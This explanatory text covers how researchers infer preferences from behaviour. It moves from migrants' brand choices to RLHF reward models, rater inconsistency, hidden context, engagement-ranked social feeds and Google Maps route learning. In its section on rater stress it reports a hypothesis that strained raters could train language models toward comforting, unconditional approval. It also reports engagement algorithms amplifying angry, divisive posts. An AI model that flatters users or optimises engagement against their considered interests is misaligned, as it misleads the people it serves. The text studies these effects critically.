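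Sales data suggest that past choices do affect later ones, over more than one timescale. Bronnenberg and colleagues cite research in which price cuts lasting days or weeks had large effects on later purchases. The preferences they measured in migrants change far more slowly. In their model, a year-long price cut raises a brand's share from 50% to 56.2%, but the share falls to 50.1% once the price goes back up. They conclude that short-term habit and the long-term formation of preferences are separate processes. Bronnenberg and Dubé add that measured brand loyalty is usually too weak to explain why some brands keep their market position for decades.

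The commenter classed both long-standing habits and what a person did yesterday as individual factors. These findings suggest an observer should treat them separately. The woman at her desk might start eating lunch again after one good meal if she has skipped it for only a week, since a deadline. If she has skipped it for 20 years, she may take a long time to change, even after moving to an office where everybody eats at one o'clock.

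### From an average to a single action

Field studies can estimate how much a source matters on average, but they usually can't show why one person did one thing. Suppose the shopper who moved between states buys her old brand of mustard today. New arrivals like her buy it 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% for locals. If past experience only pushes people towards the brand, it caused 7.6 of every 57.6 purchases, or about 13%, and the other 87% would have happened anyway. A neighbour who says she buys it because of where she grew up would usually be wrong, even though growing up there does have an effect.

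Even the 13% is uncertain, because past experience may put some people off a brand, perhaps by making them tired of it. The migrants who buy the mustard might then be largely different people from the migrants who would have bought it if they had been locals. The share of purchases that depended on the past could therefore be anything from 13% to 87% with the same averages.

A very large effect makes it easier to explain a single act. Diplomats' parking violations in New York fell by over 98% when the city began to enforce its rules, so very few of the earlier violations would have happened under enforcement, provided that nothing else important changed at the same time. We can therefore say with some confidence that a particular diplomat left a car in a loading zone in 2001 partly because there was no penalty, but we can say much less about whether that diplomat's culture made the difference.

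These estimates also apply only to the people and conditions studied. Atkin warns that people with inflexible tastes may avoid moving to places where their food is expensive, so the calories that actual migrants lose could understate what others would lose. The 40% figure for brand preferences depends on how much prices and availability happened to differ between American states, which is the limit Lewontin pointed out.

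These researchers also did not ask observers to explain what the shoppers, migrants or diplomats did. The studies show what mistake someone would make by ignoring a source, but not how often people ignore it. Mazar and Wood's coffee study comes closer to measuring this, because it compared the students' explanations with their behaviour. A similar study of migrants could ask their neighbours why the migrants buy expensive rice, and count how many say the family must be well off.

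## What happens when AI systems learn from ratings, clicks and routes

Companies that build AI systems have the same problem as the migrants' neighbours, but they observe millions of people and seldom ask for their reasons. They record which answer a person rated higher, which headline they clicked or which road they took, and use programs to infer from these records what people want.

### How ratings become a reward model

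*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a language model, a program that writes text, on people's judgements of its answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate the method with an example from PRISM, a collection of ratings of answers from many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the rater preferred the second answer. From many such comparisons, engineers fit a *reward model*, which gives every answer $y$ to a question $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. They choose the scores that make the raters' choices most likely under the formula

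$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

This is noisy rationality with $\alpha = 1$, so if 73% of raters prefer one answer, its score will be about one point higher than the other's. The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Finally, the engineers train the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

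The formula treats each rating as a slightly unreliable report of a preference the rater already had. It also treats all raters as having the same preferences, though either assumption can be wrong.

### Whether raters have a preference to report

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that many ratings do not express a preference. They distinguish four kinds of response. To illustrate them, they searched PRISM and found 44 cases in which a person had rated an identical answer to the same question more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

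| Kind of response | What happened | Example of one rater's scores for the same answer | Share of the 44 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no preference but gave a score anyway | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 57% |
| Constructed preference | The rater formed a preference on the spot from whatever stood out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 32% |
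| Measurement artefact | The rater misread the answer or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 9% |
| Genuine preference | The rater had a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 2% |

The percentages do not show how common each kind is among ratings in general, because the search left out consistent raters. The classification also depended on the researchers' judgement of what people could have preferences about. They could think of no reason to like or dislike a routine greeting, so they counted all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They would have counted a rater who enjoyed a cheerful greeting at first and later found it tiresome the same way.

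Their other dataset is from *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for requests with similar meanings and found three pairs that they judged to differ only in wording. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

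People were much more consistent when the answer was obvious. Only 5% gave such different ratings to two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 24% for the reactor requests. Some raters may also have seen a real difference between the reactor requests, since one's average rating was 15 points higher than the other's. A single researcher had decided which pairs were equivalent.

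To find out whether inconsistency affects the majority's verdict, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. They then calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random set of the same rater's scores}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as they do in general. Raters with ratios below the median rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the rest did. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

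That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix. In simulated panels of five, 17 verdicts changed when the panels contained only raters from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they contained only raters from the less consistent half. Seventeen of 150 requests is 11.3%, but the two counts together make 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine them. Even 11.3% would matter to a company that relies on small panels.

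The ratio may also penalise careful raters. Li and colleagues deliberately included both mild and severe requests, so a good rater's scores should vary within a theme. If one request asks how schools store pupils' grades and another asks for help stealing them, a careful rater might give them 5 and 90, while someone alarmed by any mention of children's records gives both 90. The second rater has the lower ratio and the higher average. This could explain why the "consistent" raters found more harm, even if nobody's preferences were unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a trained model.

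### If people construct preferences when asked

The older research that Ghafouri and colleagues draw on is a more serious challenge than their new figures. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, many of their answers were so weakly related that they might as well have been random. Later survey researchers found that the distribution of answers changes a great deal when "I don't know" is an option, so some people evidently give an opinion only because they were asked.

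Even people who think carefully can give contradictory answers. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people's choices between gambles could conflict with the prices they put on them. For example, a man may choose a 90% chance of \$10 over a 10% chance of \$80, but demand more money to give up the second gamble than the first. We would infer from his choice that he prefers the safer gamble, and from his prices that he prefers the riskier one. Other experiments found that people respond differently to a treatment depending on whether they are told that 90% of patients survive or that 10% die, although the two descriptions mean the same thing.

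Slovic concluded that people often have no complete ranking of outcomes and instead build a preference when they need one, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind. If he is right, the man with the gambles had no preference between them until someone asked, and each way of asking produced a different one. An observer who reports that the man "really" prefers the safer gamble would be making neither a source error nor a mapping error, because both require a true preference for the observer to miss.

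More data would not solve this problem. A thousand choices and a thousand prices would show precisely that the two methods disagree, but not which is right. The man might give a stable answer if asked to reflect, but reflection could have created that preference. The same applies to a rater who must decide whether a neutral reply about Kanye West is balanced or evasive. Engineers who train a language model on the rating are partly training it on the question they chose to ask.

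On this view, physiology, culture and personal history could supply considerations without supplying a ranking of the options. The political scientist John Zaller proposed that people hold a range of considerations about a political topic, and that their answer depends on which ones are on their mind when someone asks. Similarly, a woman who has never thought about working through lunch might weigh her appetite, her mother's views on proper meals and a bad experience in the canteen, and reach different conclusions on different days. Her colleague could be right about all three influences and still have no settled preference to infer from them.

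But not all preferences are like this. Ghafouri and colleagues give four signs of a genuine preference: it lasts over time, it doesn't depend on the wording of the question, it predicts what the person does, and it fits with the person's related attitudes. A devout woman's preference for keeping her fast could easily meet all four. People's choice between a correct answer and an obviously wrong one, as in the question about the South African president, probably also reveals a stable preference.

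A weak preference can be useful too. If someone prefers one answer to another in 75% of contexts, a reward model can represent this as a difference of 1.1 points. The figure is a reliable guide only if people later meet the answers in a similar mix of contexts. If the 75% came from a survey that always showed the favoured answer first, it would partly measure the effect of order, and the language model would learn that effect too.

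### Stress in the labels

A rater's state can also change while the question stays the same. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stress or distress during the work may affect which answers raters prefer. They suspect that strained raters favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval over answers that move on to practical advice.

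Let $p_0$ be the probability that an unstressed rater prefers a comforting answer to a practical one. Let $f$ be the share of ratings that come from people under stress, and $\delta$ the amount by which stress changes the probability. The share of all ratings that favour the comforting answer is then

$$\bar{p} = (1-f)\,p_0 + f\,(p_0 + \delta) = p_0 + f\delta$$

Suppose $p_0$ is 0.5, 20% of ratings come from people under stress, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer comfort. Raters will then choose the comforting answer in 53% of comparisons. Collecting more ratings will bring the result closer to 53%, not 50%, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of ratings. If stress made some raters prefer comfort and others prefer advice, the average $\delta$ could be zero and the effects would cancel out. They don't cancel out when stress tends to push people in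 the same direction.

This would happen even if each rater became stressed for unrelated private reasons. Shared working conditions, such as the same employer or a week of disturbing material, also make the ratings less independent. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, so they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The average shift is still three percentage points, but the random error grows from about 1.6 to 7.2 points, which makes the shift much harder to detect.

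The last stage of training can magnify a small shift. Moving from 50% to 53% raises the comforting answer's score by 0.12 relative to the practical one. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the model's earlier behaviour, ideal training multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by

$$e^{0.12/\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the stressed ratings make the language model's odds of giving the comforting answer rather than the practical one about 3.3 times as high.

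If the proposal is right, engineers who treat these ratings as judgements of quality are making something close to a source error. The effect resembles projection bias in people who order winter coats on cold days. Those customers can return a coat when the weather changes, but a rater whose mood improves usually cannot take back a rating.

So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data on raters' states, and the numbers in their examples are illustrative. The evidence they cite of psychological strain comes mainly from people who moderate violent or abusive content, and much less evidence exists about people who rank a language model's answers. Their most direct prediction is that the longer raters have worked with distressing material, the more they will favour unconditional approval. Testing it would require companies' private records of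 who rated what and when.

They also plan a pilot study that outsiders could run. It would give 200 prompts to three versions of one small language model, saved at successive stages of training. The prompts cover trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information, and borderline safety cases. The effect they predict should be concentrated in answers to distressed users, whereas a general increase in warmth would also appear in answers to neutral questions. They acknowledge that finding this pattern would show that their measurements can detect it, but not that stressed raters caused it, since a company might have decided to make its model comforting.

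### What pooled ratings compute

Stress is an example of *hidden context*, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as anything that affects a rating but is missing from the data the reward model receives. A rater's income, religion or hunger can be hidden context. So can the instructions, if some raters were told to judge helpfulness and others safety.

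When hidden context affects the ratings, the standard method provably ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that essentially scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. This ranking can differ from what most people prefer. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 70%, so the method ranks B first even though most raters prefer A.

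| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. B comes first because it wins every comparison with C. If the engineers had left C out of the data, A would have come first, with no change in the raters' preferences.

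Pooled comparisons also ignore how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Its makers ask users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Most users are well off and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, and poorer students may miss money they need.

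Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point from seeing the information, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Showing it is worth $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ points to the average user, but it wins only 20% of comparisons. If the poorer users gained only 2 points each, the average would be −0.4, and the information would still win 20% of comparisons. No method that uses only the comparisons can tell these two situations apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always rank answers by their average value to users.

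The standard method ranks answers correctly by average value if hidden context acts as noise with the same distribution for every answer. That may be roughly true when raters are a little careless, but it is clearly false in the Pell Grant case, where one group has much more at stake than the other.

One way to detect the problem is to have the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They measured how often different reward models scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one when the user had tried to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. They also measured how often the models agreed with raters about which answer to an ordinary question was more helpful.

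| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on helpfulness ratings | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained only on harmlessness ratings | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, using the low end of a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version roughly halved the preference for harmful answers and reduced agreement about helpfulness by two percentage points. It did this without information about which instructions any rater had followed. But a wide range of scores shows only that something is missing from the data. In the lunch example, this method could show that people disagree about whether to eat at one o'clock, but not that some are fasting and others are ill.

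### Cultural differences among raters

When raters are divided along cultural lines, a reward model can score strong disagreement the same way as indifference. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about official privileges for the Bumiputera, a category that includes Malays and indigenous groups. Overall, 49% supported keeping the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment for all races and religions. Among Malays, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. A reward model trained on the pooled answers would score the two positions almost equally, just as it would if respondents hardly cared about the issue.

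Chua and colleagues also collected new ratings from 20 Malaysians of various ages and ethnic groups. For each of 107 questions on locally sensitive subjects, three people independently judged whether each of three answers was acceptable. On 79% of the questions, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. Training a model to give a single winning answer would discard the other acceptable ones. For example, someone who asks when Malaysia became independent might accept 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

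The 79% figure is not itself evidence of cultural differences. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If every participant had a 65% chance of accepting each answer, whatever their background, about 80% of questions would have had two or more acceptable answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, some of which mentioned local customs or history. With only three people per question, assigned at random, the study can't measure how much Malaysia's ethnic groups differ.

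The PluriHarms data give a rough measure of how raters differ. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to rate requests as more harmful, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ratings. Neither raters' ethnicity nor how important religion was to them predicted ratings on its own. Together, the raters' characteristics explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed the characteristics to interact, while features of the requests explained 27%.

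Like Lewontin's shares of variance, these percentages depend on which raters and requests the researchers included. They chose requests that ranged from harmless to plainly dangerous, so the requests were bound to explain much of the variation. In a study of borderline religious jokes, the raters' backgrounds might matter far more.

People from different backgrounds may also understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Consistency checks would not reveal the problem, because each could give the same rating every time. Both raters might want accuracy from an encyclopedia and sympathy from a friend, and disagree only about which of these "helpful" refers to. An engineer would then be wrong to conclude that they value different things.

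### When a click is not a preference

Websites collect far more clicks than ratings, but a click may be even weaker evidence of what someone wants. Armstrong's clickbait detector shows why. Its programmer collects clickbait headlines, trains a neural network on them and adjusts the network's settings until the results look right. To choose the headlines, the programmer has to judge that people are likely to click on an article but would not really want to read it. Clicks cannot supply the second judgement, so the programmer relies on their own understanding of other people, which enters the system through the choice of examples.

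Armstrong does not object to this, since people often agree about clickbait. But he expects such a detector to do badly on new kinds of cases. A network that has learned to recognise "You won't believe what happened next" may miss a sober-looking headline that misleads readers just as much.

Most recommendation systems do not try to make this distinction. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model people whose choices in the moment conflict with what they want on reflection, and a platform that tries to benefit them but can observe only their engagement, such as how long they stay. Whether more engagement is good for users depends on how the platform's content changes.

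A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A woman opens a video app after deciding the visit will be worth her time. Once she is watching, impulse determines how many videos she sees. Each video takes time that is worth 2 points to her.

| Version of the app | Value of each video on reflection | Videos per visit | Total value after the cost of her time |
|---|---|---|---|
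| Original | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Better videos | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| More cliffhangers | 2.2 | 10 | 2 |
| Even more cliffhangers | 1.9 | 20 | −2 |

Better videos make her better off and more cliffhangers make her worse off, but both double her viewing, so the platform cannot tell them apart by counting videos. If the platform adds even more cliffhangers, she may watch 20 videos on her next visit, realise it was not worth it and delete the app. In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model, engagement likewise rises steadily until people suddenly quit.

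In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement with what people said they wanted. They recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten posts selected by Twitter's algorithm and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. At the time, Twitter ranked posts by predicting actions such as replying, reposting or lingering for two minutes. Participants saw the posts in random order and said how each made them feel and whether they wanted more like it.

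The algorithm's selection was angrier than the recent posts by 0.47 standard deviations. It was also more partisan and more hostile to people's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and it made readers feel worse about those opponents. The comparison with recent posts matters because people choose whom to follow, and someone who follows only angry commentators may want an angry feed.

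Participants' answers showed no preference for the political posts that the algorithm had chosen. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm ranked their feed, so an observer who relied on time spent would conclude that users liked the algorithm's choices.

The survey answers may not reveal what people really want. Some participants may have formed a preference only when asked, or been embarrassed to admit that they enjoy an argument. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by the participants' stated preferences, the feed was less angry and hostile, but it may also have contained more posts that agreed with the participants' existing views. Whether that would be better for them depends on whether wanting to avoid disagreement is a considered preference or another impulse.

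Treating impulsive clicks as considered choices is a mapping error, but clicks can also lead to source errors. A man may open an app at eleven every night out of habit and click on whatever appears. If politics happens to fill the feed at that hour and the platform concludes that he visits because he is interested in politics, it will show him more of it. He will keep opening the app out of habit, which will seem to confirm the platform's conclusion.

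### Why routes were easier

Google has had more success inferring preferences from behaviour at a very large scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a method that uses recorded trips to learn which roads travellers prefer, taking into account travel time, distance, road surface and other features. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that the method learned from 110 million trips and that its reward function had 360 million adjustable numbers.

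The researchers report that route quality, measured by how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took, improved by 16% for driving and 24% for two-wheelers. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The new method still missed the exact route about half the time, although many of the routes it got wrong overlapped with most of the real trip.

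The mapping was manageable because the researchers knew where each trip ended, so they did not have to infer the traveller's goal. They also had a map of the available roads and could predict fairly well how long each would take. In the lunch example, this is like knowing that the woman wants to eat, what the canteen is serving and how long the queue is, and having to infer only which dish she prefers.

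They also did not need an exact account of how people choose. Tests on a smaller set of cities compared several assumptions about drivers, using the same type of reward function. Assuming that drivers always take the best route gave exact matches on 46.8% of trips, while three methods that allowed for some randomness gave between 49.9% and 50.3%. Allowing for mistakes helped, but the exact form of the mistakes made little difference. Giving the reward function more detail mattered more, raising the share of matches from 45.5% to 50.3% with the best of these methods.

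A preference for certain roads also carries over from one trip to another. Someone who avoids rough surfaces on the way to work will probably avoid them on the way to the dentist, so the program can score each stretch of road once and use the scores for any destination. Siththaranjan and colleagues' college chatbot can't reuse scores for sentences in this way, because the same sentence about the Pell Grant may be vital to one student and useless to another.

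The measure of success was also less demanding than the one Armstrong has in mind. A matching route shows that the program predicted what the traveller did, not that the traveller was happy with the route. The travellers had navigation switched on, and some were probably following the app's suggestions. If so, their routes partly reflect earlier recommendations, and a driver who always follows the app would seem to prefer whatever it suggests.

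The program could also succeed without identifying the source of anyone's preferences. A flat road suits both a cyclist with bad knees and one who has ridden it since school. The program would need to tell them apart only if the city opened a shorter route with a steep hill.
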